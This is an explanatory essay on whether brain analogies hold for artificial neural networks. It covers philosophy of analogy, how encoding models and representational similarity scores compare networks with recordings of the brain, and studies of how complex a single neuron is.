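# Brain Analogies for Neural Networks: Which Comparisons Have Been Tested

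## What positive, negative and neutral analogies are

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It is named after the nerve cells of the brain, and the comparison is as old as the field. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) recounts that McCulloch and Pitts wrote about networks of idealised neurons in 1943. People have reasoned from brains to networks ever since. Someone who knows that a stroke can take away a person's speech and leave most other abilities intact might conclude that brains have separate parts for separate jobs, and that neural networks do too because they resemble brains. They might then expect that engineers could find the part of a network that does something dangerous and remove it.

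In philosophy, an analogical argument starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that there is a further one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such a conclusion is usually not certain, only supported to some degree. The degree of support depends on details that this short definition leaves out.

### Brains and networks in outline

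A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other neurons on fine branches, and when enough signals arrive close together, it sends a brief electrical pulse down a longer fibre. The junction where that fibre meets the next cell is a synapse. At most synapses, the pulse releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to send its own pulse. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strengths, which is a large part of how brains store what they learn.

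A unit, the network's counterpart of a neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers x₁ to xₙ by a number called a weight, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function f. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). A common choice of f keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, the sum is 1.5, and so is the output. If the second weight is −2 instead, the sum is −3 and the output is 0. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. To train the network, a program puts in an example, measures how far the final output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Like most introductions, *Making AI 'Smart'* (2021) pairs units with neurons and weights with synapses, but it concedes that a synapse is much more complex than a number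 in a matrix.

Two network designs matter most for comparisons with brains. A convolutional network processes images by sliding a small set of weights across the picture, so that the same detector (for an edge, say) works at every position. Later layers combine these features into larger shapes. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention then computes how much each piece should take from the others. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text.

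Comparing a network with a brain also requires recordings of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of neurons by a few seconds. It covers the whole brain without surgery, but each point in the image averages over a very large number of cells. Electrodes, thin wires in or on the brain, pick up electrical activity to the thousandth of a second and can sometimes isolate a single neuron, but they reach only a few places. Because they require surgery, the data come from animals and from patients who have the operation for medical reasons.

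### Two columns

In the argument about separate parts, the brain is the source, the system people reason from, and the network is the target, the system they reason to. The terms for comparing the two come from Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, and from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who applied them to scientific models in a 1966 book. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is someone who wonders whether there are people on the moon. The positive analogy consists of the properties that people accept as common to source and target, such as the spherical shape of Earth and moon. The negative analogy consists of the properties that only one of the two has, such as Earth's atmosphere. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart, which in this example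 is the presence of humans. The neutral property that an argument is about is called the hypothetical analogy.

Here is Hesse's table for brains and networks, as someone might fill it in before looking at any experiments.

| | Brain (source) | Network (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Many simple elements send signals through connections | Many simple units send numbers through weighted connections |
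| Positive | Experience changes the connections | Training changes the weights |
| Negative | Neurons signal in pulses | Units output a number |
| Negative | Nobody can copy one brain's connections into another | Anyone who has the file can copy every weight |
| Neutral | People can report some of what goes on in their heads | ? |
| Hypothetical | Damage to one part can remove one ability and spare the rest | ? |

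Hesse called the relations across a row of the table horizontal and those down a column vertical. For example, the similarity between changing synapses and changing weights is a horizontal relation, while the causal link between a brain's separate parts and the features that produce them is a vertical one.

Even the top rows are open to dispute. *Deep neural networks as nested dynamical systems* (2021) argues that it is wrong to pair units with nerve cells. Units manage the changing weights, so it pairs them with synapses instead, and the wires between them with nerve cells. A property's row can also depend on how the property is worded. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) reads Hesse's negative analogy as including properties that both systems have but realise differently. On that reading, "experience changes the connections" is a similarity, but a full account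 of how experience changes them might be a difference.

Keynes used the terms slightly differently, to discuss a generalisation drawn from a set of examined cases. In his account, new cases support the generalisation by differing from the old ones, because each difference rules out a coincidence that might have explained the pattern. One very different case can therefore be worth more than many similar ones. His negative analogy strengthens a conclusion, whereas differences between a source and a single target usually weaken it. By Keynes's reasoning, finding the same feature in a hundred networks trained on the same photographs is weaker evidence about networks in general than one might expect from a hundred cases.

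### Franklin's thirteenth property

Benjamin Franklin provides a clear example of naming a neutral item and then testing it. In 1749 he listed twelve ways in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path, its swift motion, the crack it makes and the way metals conduct it. He noted that pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, but that nobody knew whether it attracts lightning. He reasoned that since the two agree wherever they can be compared, they probably agree in this as well. He ended his note with "Let the experiment be made" (reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

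Others tested the conjecture before Franklin did. In May 1752, Thomas-François Dalibard and a colleague named Delor each confirmed it in France using a metal spike at the top of a tall structure, a method Franklin had suggested, according to American Heritage's *1752 250 years ago*. Franklin flew his kite about a month later. In the letter quoted in the Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin and the Kite Experiment*, he describes drawing sparks from a key on the wet string, charging a jar from it, and repeating the experiments that people usually did with a rubbed glass globe.

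The twelve similarities had made the thirteenth worth testing, and the experiment moved it into the positive analogy. Philosophers distinguish two senses in which a claim like this can be "plausible". It can have some degree of probability, or it can merely deserve investigation. Many analogical arguments are meant to show only that a claim deserves investigation. People who talk loosely about brains and networks often mistake an argument for running an experiment for a reason to believe the claim being tested.

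### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy, and critics have found each of them too strict.

Hesse required a material analogy, in which some of the similarities must be observable. People noticed the likeness between an echo and a reflection, for example, long before they had theories of sound and light. But some of the most fruitful analogies in physics are purely formal. Ohm's law for a wire, Δv = iR, has the same form as Poiseuille's law for a pipe, Δp = V̇k (the pressure difference equals the rate of flow times a constant), and the comparison works whether or not the wire looks like a pipe. This matters for neural networks because a program on a chip shares almost no visible features with a brain. On a narrow reading of Hesse, most comparisons between them would fail before anyone measured anything.

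Her causal condition requires the property under discussion to be causally connected, within the source, to the properties the source shares with the target. Franklin is the standard counterexample. He knew that his twelve particulars and the pull of a metal point went together, but he knew of no causal link between them, and his argument was still a good one. The condition remains a useful prompt to look for causal links. Suppose brains have separate parts because long nerve fibres take a lot of energy to grow and maintain. Distance imposes no such burden on a network in software, so the argument about separate parts would lose its basis, however many other similarities there are.

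The last condition is that the negative analogy may not include any essential property of the source. Physicists treated heat as a fluid, with much success, until they found that heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so for Hesse this finding made the analogy unacceptable. The objection is that no property is essential in general, because what is essential depends on the inference. A rectangle and a box differ in many ways, yet someone who has proved that the square has the largest area for a given perimeter can sensibly guess that the cube has the largest volume for a given surface area. Similarly, neurons send pulses and units do not, but this difference might be decisive in an argument about energy use and irrelevant in one about separate parts.

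### Why counting does not work

Counting accepted similarities for an analogy and accepted differences against it is a poor way to judge how well it supports a conclusion, because a similarity can be real and still have no bearing on that conclusion. Peter Achinstein gives the example of swans and line segments. Let "has the same colour as", among swans, correspond to "is congruent with", among line segments. Both relations are reflexive (everything bears the relation to itself), symmetric (if a bears it to b, then b bears it to a) and transitive (if a bears it to b and b to c, then a bears it to c). Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so counting these similarities would make it somewhat more likely that congruent line segments gather in groups too, which is absurd. In the same way, a brain and a data centre both use energy and give off heat, but neither fact helps anyone decide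 whether a network has separate parts.

Irrelevant similarities also influence which analogies people use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which participants had to argue persuasively about a scenario whose structure matched a film they had seen. 70 per cent used the film as an analogy when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Shared words such as "neuron", "memory" and "attention" are a kind of surface similarity, and may well make people think of the brain more readily than is justified.

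The philosopher John Norton goes further, arguing in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. In his view, an inference is justified by a particular fact that covers both systems, the "fact of analogy", which people discover by measuring. His best illustration is the Reynolds analogy in engineering, the idea that a moving fluid loses momentum and heat by the same mechanism. Its exact form is the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St the rate of heat transfer. Engineers like it because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. They decided whether to trust it by measuring both sides of the equation, not by weighing similarities against differences. It fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and is a rather poor approximation for turbulent gases.

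The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Norton's approach gives people no useful criteria when the shared fact is what they are trying to establish. This is usually the case with brains and networks. It seems best to follow Norton in stating a comparison precisely enough to measure, and to use Hesse's questions about causes and essential differences to help choose what to measure.

### Tests and statuses

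A comparison counts as tested when someone has stated it so that it could fail, measured it in both systems or intervened on one of them, and ruled out at least the most obvious rival explanation. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) sets much the same standard, saying that brain analogies are scientifically useful only if they yield predictions that experiments could falsify.

The argument about separate parts fails the first requirement because almost any result would fit it. A better version is that removing some set of a network's units ruins arithmetic but spares spelling, which an experimenter can test by switching units off. Even if arithmetic collapses and spelling survives, arithmetic may simply be the more fragile skill, which any damage of that size would hit first. To rule that out, the experimenter needs to find other units whose removal ruins spelling but spares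 arithmetic. Galileo faced a similar problem when he took the moving dark patches on the moon for the shadows of mountains. Norton points out that this inference was safe only if nothing else could produce the pattern, and that Galileo himself had proposed a dense layer around the moon that might bend light.

After such tests a comparison has one of four statuses:

- Supported: the predicted similarity appeared, and the rival explanations that researchers checked do not account for it.
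- Contradicted: a test that could have found the similarity found a difference.
- Mixed: sound tests disagree, or the similarity appears in some networks, tasks or brain areas and is absent from others.
- Untested: nobody has run a test that meets the requirements, however suggestive the resemblance.

Calling an analogy positive, negative or neutral means little without specifying the level of detail. The neuroscientist David Marr explained why using a cash register. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (Chirimuuta, 2022) describes his three levels. At the top level, the register adds because a shop needs totals. At the middle level, it represents numbers in some format, such as Arabic or Roman numerals, and follows a procedure for adding them. The bottom level is its physical parts. Two registers can agree on every total but use different procedures and parts, so the claim that they are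 alike is supported for the task and contradicted for the procedure. The same could be true of a person and a network that both name the animal in a photograph.

Chirimuuta also warns that brains may not divide neatly into the levels of Marr's scheme. Marr explained all three levels with machines before he discussed any nervous system, and machines have tidy levels because engineers design them that way. A match at the coarse level is therefore a poor reason to assume that the finer differences have no effect.

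### Whose similarities?

In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta argues that the similarities in a positive analogy depend partly on the researcher's aims and techniques. She rejects the view used so far, that they are simply properties the two systems have. Her example compares the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that recognises objects, with a convolutional network that classifies images. Many neuroscientists would say that the ventral stream literally carries out a computation, as the network does, in a different material. Chirimuuta calls the similarity "perspectival" because a researcher arrives, through experiment and modelling, at an idealised pattern that fits both systems. She presents this as a departure from Hesse.

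If she is right, the purpose and the method of measurement become part of the claim, so two groups can reach different verdicts on "the network sees as the brain does" without either having made a mistake. A comparison can still fail. Engineers chose to compare friction with heat transfer for convenience, and measurements contradicted the comparison in most kinds of flow. On her view, though, a similarity that serves one purpose may not serve another. If a network's activity predicts recordings from the ventral stream well, that similarity serves the purpose of modelling vision (how much such scores mean is a separate matter). Someone who wants to forecast how the network will behave in a new situation needs a different test.

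Chirimuuta's example also runs in the opposite direction from the argument about strokes, because the network is the source and the brain is the target. Neuroscientists often work this way, since they can read every weight in a network but not in a brain. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) accepts the practice if researchers construct the comparison carefully, and warns that ignoring the differences leads to faulty science. Arguing in both directions can also be circular, as when researchers cite a claim about the brain as evidence about networks, but that claim rests mainly on the brain's resemblance to a network.

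## How similarity between brains and networks is measured

Most claims that a network represents things as a brain does are based on one of two methods. An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's activations, the outputs of its units. Representational similarity analysis compares which stimuli produce similar responses in each system. Each method summarizes the comparison as a single number, and researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from it.

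### An encoding model, step by step

An experimenter shows the same images to an animal and a network. Electrodes record how strongly a site in the animal's visual cortex responds to each image, and a program stores the activations of one layer of the network. The experimenter then uses most of the images to fit a linear regression, which gives each unit in the layer a weight so that the weighted sum of activations matches the recorded responses as closely as possible. The network's own weights do not change.

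A layer can have more units than there are images, and with that much freedom a regression can fit anything, including noise. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, describe the usual remedy, ridge regression, which minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y holds the recorded responses, X the activations (one row per image) and w the weights. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The regression is linear because a flexible enough one could learn to predict the recorded responses from raw pixels, and we would then learn nothing about the network from its success.

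Suppose the layer has only two units, a and b, and the fitted regression is 5 + 4a − 2b spikes per second. The experimenter tests it on images that played no part in the fitting (the numbers are invented):

| Held-out image | a | b | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 3 | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Face | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Bridge | 2 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Leaf | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.73. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of images, but the calculation is the same.

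Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. The recorded values are averages over repeated showings, so experimenters can estimate this variation by splitting the repeats into two halves and correlating them. If the halves correlate at 0.6, a standard correction for having used only half the data gives the full average a reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. A perfect model would correlate with that average at √0.75, or about 0.87, which is called the noise ceiling. Dividing a model's raw correlation of 0.73 by this ceiling gives 0.84. Researchers repeat the procedure for every recording site and take the median as the brain score, often reporting only the layer that did best.

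A brain score misses many differences between a network's activity and a brain's. Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation. The regression can also use any of the network's units. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, point out that a single unit could in principle account for thousands of cells, and that simple features from an early layer could account for a late brain area. The regression predicts brain activity from network activity but not the reverse, so network activity with no counterpart in the brain does not lower the score. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, add that the regression builds a "synthetic neuron" from whichever activations improve the prediction, and those may contribute little to how the network recognises objects.

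### Comparing similarities instead of responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain with a network without matching units to neurons. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher computes how much the responses to the two stimuli differ across all the recorded cells, then does the same across the units of a network layer. Suppose the brain's differences are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and car, and 0.8 for dog and car, and the network's are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The two lists correlate at 0.95, which is the RSA score. With 100 images, there are 4,950 pairs.

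The method discards all information about which cell or unit does what, and its results depend on how the researcher measures difference. Grujičić and Illari list correlation, cosine, Euclidean distance and others in current use, and report that the choice can change the result and that researchers usually make it without careful theoretical justification. Doerig and colleagues point out that a network's score can also change when its behavior does not. Multiplying a unit's output by a constant and shrinking its outgoing connections to compensate leaves the network's behavior exactly the same but changes the distances between its response patterns.

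### From prediction to mechanism

People often move from such a score to a claim about how the network works. Written out, the argument is:

1. This network's activity predicts activity in a brain area very well.
2. If a network's activity predicts brain activity very well, the network works as the brain does.
3. So this network works as the brain does.

The conclusion follows, but Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that nobody really believes the second premise. Changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for people to see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, so the network does not do what people do. Anyone who held the second premise would have to conclude that the network's activity does not predict brain activity. Researchers never conclude this, and instead say that the network needs different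 training or a better design.

Researchers actually believe the converse, that a network which works as the brain does will predict brain activity. From this premise, it doesn't follow that a network which predicts brain activity works as the brain does. That inference has the form "if Q then P; P; therefore Q", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two clocks that look the same from outside, one driven by cogs and the other by a chip. Both show the time, but nobody can learn about the cogs by studying the chip. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for cases where different mechanisms produce the same behavior, and the two cash registers that agree on every total are another example.

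"Works as the brain does" is also vague. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) presents the philosophers Craver and Kaplan's condition that a model explains something only if it describes the underlying mechanism to some extent, not just inputs and outputs. Cao and Yamins later loosened the condition, which still requires more than accurate prediction but lets a model leave out detail and doesn't require it to copy the brain's structure exactly.

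### How surprising is a match?

Affirming the consequent is a mistake in deductive logic, yet a great deal of good evidence has this form. A wet street does not prove that it has rained, but it makes rain more likely, and how much more depends on how often streets get wet for other reasons. The same reply is open to someone who cites a brain score. In terms of odds:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same mechanism) / P(match | different mechanisms)

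The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone initially gives a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a network and a brain area share a mechanism at some stated level of detail. Suppose also that a network with the same mechanism would reach the observed score 90 per cent of the time. If the only alternative were a network that computes random functions of the image, the chance of such a score might be one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio would then be 900, and the odds would rise to 225 to 1, a probability above 99 per cent. But if the alternative were a network of a different design trained on similar photographs, it might reach the score 60 per cent of the time. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the probability would rise from 20 to 27 per cent.

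How strongly a match between a network and a brain counts as evidence depends almost entirely on the alternative it is compared with. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use random functions as the alternative and call the match extremely unlikely by that standard. This baseline is weak because, as they note, untrained networks with a good design are far from random functions and often predict brain activity well above chance.

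They also make a better argument, that hard tasks have few solutions. Two systems that both solve a hard task will then probably resemble each other inside, and matches between different mechanisms will be rare. They prove versions of this for pairs of networks. If two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no units to spare, and one network's activity is a linear function of the other's at two neighbouring layers, then individual units in the earlier layer must match too. A linear match at the final layer also forces matches at the layers before it. The proofs assume layers of weighted sums followed by particular simple functions. Nobody has shown that a brain area meets these conditions, or that a large network has no units to spare. For real comparisons, the theorems therefore give a reason to expect matches between different mechanisms to be rare, but they don't establish how rare.

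Guest and Martin doubt that appealing to probabilities answers their objection. They argue that inference to the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and the field may not have them yet. Using a likelihood ratio also requires such alternatives, because estimating its denominator means building rival mechanisms and measuring how well they score.

### Networks in the brain's place

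Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew, then checked whether the usual similarity scores picked out that design from six candidates. Three candidates were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). The others were a vision transformer, a "mixer" (which uses neither convolution nor attention) and CORnet-S, a recurrent network, in which activity loops back. In all but one case, the correct candidate had the same design and training data as the network that replaced the brain, but different random starting weights. There was no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates, so the test was much easier than any experiment on a brain.

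For most layers the correct design scored highest on linear regression, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S a wrong one did. CORnet-S could even predict a hidden ResNet18 better than a candidate ResNet18 could. A researcher who trusted that score would have wrongly concluded that the hidden network had recurrent connections. Han and colleagues cite two studies that drew this kind of conclusion about real brains. One argued for recurrent connections in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted it better. The other stressed feedforward connections (which carry signals only forward) because purely feedforward networks scored higher.

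A relative of RSA called centred kernel alignment did better, always ranking the correct design first, though sometimes by a narrow margin. Both methods did poorly on the broader question of whether a hidden network used convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three hidden networks, leaving out exact copies of the hidden designs. Scores for the two families overlapped at almost every layer. For ResNet34, a hidden convolutional network, regression scores did not differ significantly between the families at six layers.

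Han and colleagues scored a wide range of networks against recordings from monkey visual cortex. In three of the four areas, the scores had standard deviations below 0.03, even though the networks' designs had little in common. AlexNet also predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If a network with the right design would score no higher than current networks do, these scores can do little to identify a better model.

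The scores are still useful despite the experiment's results. Identification improved with depth and with more natural images, and centred kernel alignment was more reliable when computed on every unit instead of a sample. A high score is decent evidence that two systems have similar representations, meaning patterns of activity in response to stimuli, but poor evidence about the design that produces them. For design, the likelihood ratio seems to be much closer to 1.5 than to 900.

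### Equal scores, different dimensions

Even at the level of representations, a model can differ from the brain in ways that a single similarity score doesn't show. If fMRI measures a brain area at 1,000 points, each image produces 1,000 numbers, but most of the reliable variation between images may lie along a few directions, which are patterns in which some points go up together while others go down. One model might capture one direction very well and miss the rest, while another captures all of them moderately well and has the same average accuracy.

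Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to tell such cases apart. They used fMRI data from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times, and looked at seven early and middle areas of visual cortex. For each area, they split the repeats in two and found the directions that one half reliably predicted in the other. They then computed how much of each direction u a given model recovers:

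coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the model's predictions. Coverage is 1 if u lies entirely within that span and 0 if u is perpendicular to it. The model's recovery profile is the list of coverages, weighted towards the most reliable directions. Replacing the model with another person's brain in the same calculation shows what one human visual system can normally recover from another.

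In 29 of the pairs that Nakamura and colleagues compared, a network trained on a huge collection of photographs and an untrained network of the same design had almost equal accuracy, with an average difference of only 0.0024. Their recovery profiles differed much more, by 0.149 on average in favour of the trained network. For scale, the researchers looked at pairs of human brains that predicted a third brain equally well. Nine in ten of those pairs differed by less than 0.035, and 23 of the 29 network pairs exceeded that figure.

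The method has been tried only on early and middle visual areas, still relies on linear prediction, and does not identify what the directions represent. Nakamura and colleagues also warn against treating high recovery in one area as evidence that a whole network is brain-like.

### Other kinds of evidence

Correlations don't show whether the shared activity has any effect, but interventions can help test this, and Grujičić and Illari examine two. In 2019 Bashivan and colleagues used a network and a fitted regression to synthesise images that should strongly activate chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's ventral stream. Some images pushed sites beyond their usual maximum activity, and other images activated one site while keeping activity in its neighbours low. Sexton and Love (2022) translated brain recordings into the format of a network layer, substituted them for the layer's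 own activity, and checked whether the rest of the network still named the object correctly.

The studies disagree about which network layers correspond to which brain areas. Bashivan and colleagues relied on the common finding that early layers match early brain areas and late layers match late ones, and their images succeeded in driving neurons. Sexton and Love found that every area of the ventral stream, including the earliest, matched the late layers best. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the field has made progress in predicting and controlling neurons but has not yet explained object recognition. They point out that Bashivan and colleagues never traced how the driven neurons affected the animal's behaviour, and that Sexton and Love's result depends on the translation. Switching off units, as in the test of arithmetic and spelling, is another intervention.

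Carefully chosen stimuli can distinguish mechanisms that give similar results on ordinary photographs. Han and colleagues suggest changing two distant parts of an image and measuring whether the effect of one change depends on the other. This could happen in a layer where every unit receives input from the whole image, but should not happen in a convolutional layer where each unit receives input from a small patch. Because the two designs predict different results, this experiment would test them more directly than another round of similarity scoring.

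Errors are informative for a similar reason. Suppose a person and a network each misname 10 images out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about one. If they share eight, and make the same wrong guesses, their overall accuracy isn't enough to explain the overlap. Doerig and colleagues recommend detailed comparisons of errors and reaction times, along with tests on unfamiliar kinds of image, because overall accuracy is not very informative now that networks match people on many tasks. Shared errors can also occur because an image is hard for anyone to recognize, such as a blurred photograph, so the experimenter has to control for the difficulty of each image.

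How high a score a network should be expected to reach depends on what it is compared with. The noise ceiling compares a brain with itself on another occasion. Comparison with another person's brain is arguably fairer, since a second person still sees in a human way even though her neurons predict the first person's imperfectly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose judging models on both behaviour and internal representations, up to the limit of what careful biological measurements allow. Yamins and Nayebi describe the goal as a model that differs from real individuals no more than they differ from each other. This is much stricter than requiring a high correlation, but it would not satisfy Guest and Martin, who object to Turing-style tests because such tests establish what a system does and leave open how it does it.

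### Judging the programme instead of the model

Some of this disagreement is about what the models are for. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, considers researchers who want to know whether the brain codes the timing and pitch of sounds separately or together. They could build a model by hand for each hypothesis and see which fits brain recordings better. A network trained to classify sounds may predict the recordings better than any of these models and still not answer the question, because nobody knows what its units represent. Critics call this replacing one black box with another. Thompson argues that such disputes are really about what counts as scientific progress, and that people need to state their goal before they can settle them.

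Doerig and colleagues take their account of progress from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly and a belt of hypotheses that they do. For example, when the planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. A prediction always depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the theory, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it keeps producing new predictions, some of which are correct, and degenerating if it only keeps confirming much the same ideas.

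The core of what Doerig and colleagues call neuroconnectionism is the idea that networks, defined by their design, training data, objectives and learning rules, are the best language for theories of the brain. The claim that a convolutional network models human vision belongs to the belt, the set of claims that can be revised without giving up the core. On this view, a network's misclassification of an altered panda image as a gibbon shows that current networks lack whatever makes human vision robust, and that researchers should look for it, but does not refute the programme. Doerig and colleagues, most of whom work on such models themselves, judge the programme highly progressive.

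This is a reasonable defence of continuing the research against critics who would abandon networks because today's fail in ways humans don't. It also gives those critics a standard for judging the programme. A string of papers reporting that each new network scores well on the same recordings would look a lot like degeneration, particularly if very different designs score the same. Because the defence protects the programme's core by allowing individual models to fail, it isn't evidence for any of them. However well the programme as a whole is doing, reasoning from the brain to a particular network requires evidence that the network shares the relevant mechanism.

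## Is an artificial unit like a neuron?

Engineers and neuroscientists both use the word "neuron", and the shared term combines three separate claims. The first is that an artificial unit computes roughly what a nerve cell computes. The second is that one cell or unit represents one concept. The third is that people can compare brains and networks by counting their parts, matching weights to synapses and a chip's operations to a brain's activity. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and the kind of evidence for each is very different.

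### What one cell computes

The artificial unit descends from the perceptron, a model of the neuron. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) recounts that the perceptron drew on what neuroscientists knew in the 1950s. Nobody disputes that real neurons differ from the unit physically. A neuron's pulses, or spikes, are all about the same size, so it can vary only how many it sends and when. A unit outputs a number, which modellers often interpret as a rate of spikes, ignoring their timing. A neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, can transform those inputs before they reach the cell body. Neurons come in many types, and most either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them, while a unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, spread through tissue and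 change how whole populations of neurons respond.

Artificial networks can label photographs without spikes, so that task doesn't require them. Spikes may still matter to the brain's computation, or they may just be a reliable way to send a signal down a long fibre. A list of differences between artificial units and neurons can't settle which is true. It would help to know how much the two differ.

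Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large a network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed random spikes into its synapses and trained networks to predict, from the same spikes, the neuron's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond.

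The researchers began with a much simpler simulated neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly using the previous 80 milliseconds of input, so a unit is a good model of the textbook neuron. Every ordinary network they tried failed to imitate the detailed cell. They needed a temporal convolutional network, which slides its weights along time instead of across a picture, with seven layers of 128 channels. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, this network assigns the higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.991). The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the depth at five to eight layers.

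Most of that depth came from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor. At an ordinary excitatory synapse, the arriving chemical opens a channel and current flows. An NMDA receptor also needs the voltage around it to be raised already, so the effect of one synapse depends on what its neighbours are doing. Its current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. In a weighted sum, each input adds the same amount whatever the others do. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell equally well. A network with a single hidden unit still failed, so the receptor explains much, but not all, of the difference between the cell and an artificial unit.

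A single unit that responds when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which requires responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone must trigger the unit, so the weights must satisfy w₁ > t and w₂ > t. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must not respond, so t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the unit also responds when both inputs are on. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which a single dendrite could compute XOR, because certain calcium spikes are largest when the input just reaches threshold and stronger input dampens them.

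*What can a neuron compute* (2026) goes much further by training a network to imitate a simulated rat cell, then using that imitation to work out how to adjust the cell's synapses. The tuned cell classified images and sounds much better than a perceptron, and solved XOR and 10-bit parity (deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are on). Removing the dendritic nonlinearities made it perform much worse. These results show what such a cell could compute if something set its synapses well, but not that a living cell ever performs these computations.

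### How much depends on the imitator

Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training had failed to find, and they released their data so that others could look for one. Multiplying seven layers by 128 channels gives 896, or roughly a thousand units per neuron. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, less carefully repeat the figure of 1,000 as part of a case that the whole analogy is invalid.

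Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a smaller imitator with a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, and a small network that combines the synaptic inputs before they reach those memories. It matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million in the original convolutional network. A version that first sums neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed about 8,000. Much of the cell's apparent complexity therefore came from a poor fit between the cell and the kind of network first used to imitate it.

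Even the smaller models are more complex than a single artificial unit. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 memories for accurate predictions, and performance fell significantly when they removed the hidden layer that combines the inputs. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that Poirazi and Mel, working at a coarser level of detail, found in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal cell's output takes at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the threshold at the cell body.

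Comparisons between cells are on firmer ground if the imitator stays the same. Aizenbud and colleagues (2026) trained networks of three layers and 128 channels on 24 simulated neurons, and Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs* gives the index they computed:

FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

A cell scores 0 on the difficulty index if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.999, 0.5 if the AUC is 0.99, and 1 if it is 0.9. Human cortical cells were harder to imitate than those of other mammals. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes the difference from rat cells to larger, more complex dendrites and steeper NMDA effects. The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, presents this difference as a possible explanation of human cognitive abilities. That inference seems too quick to me,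 because things that compute nothing useful, such as a falling leaf, can also be hard for a network to imitate.

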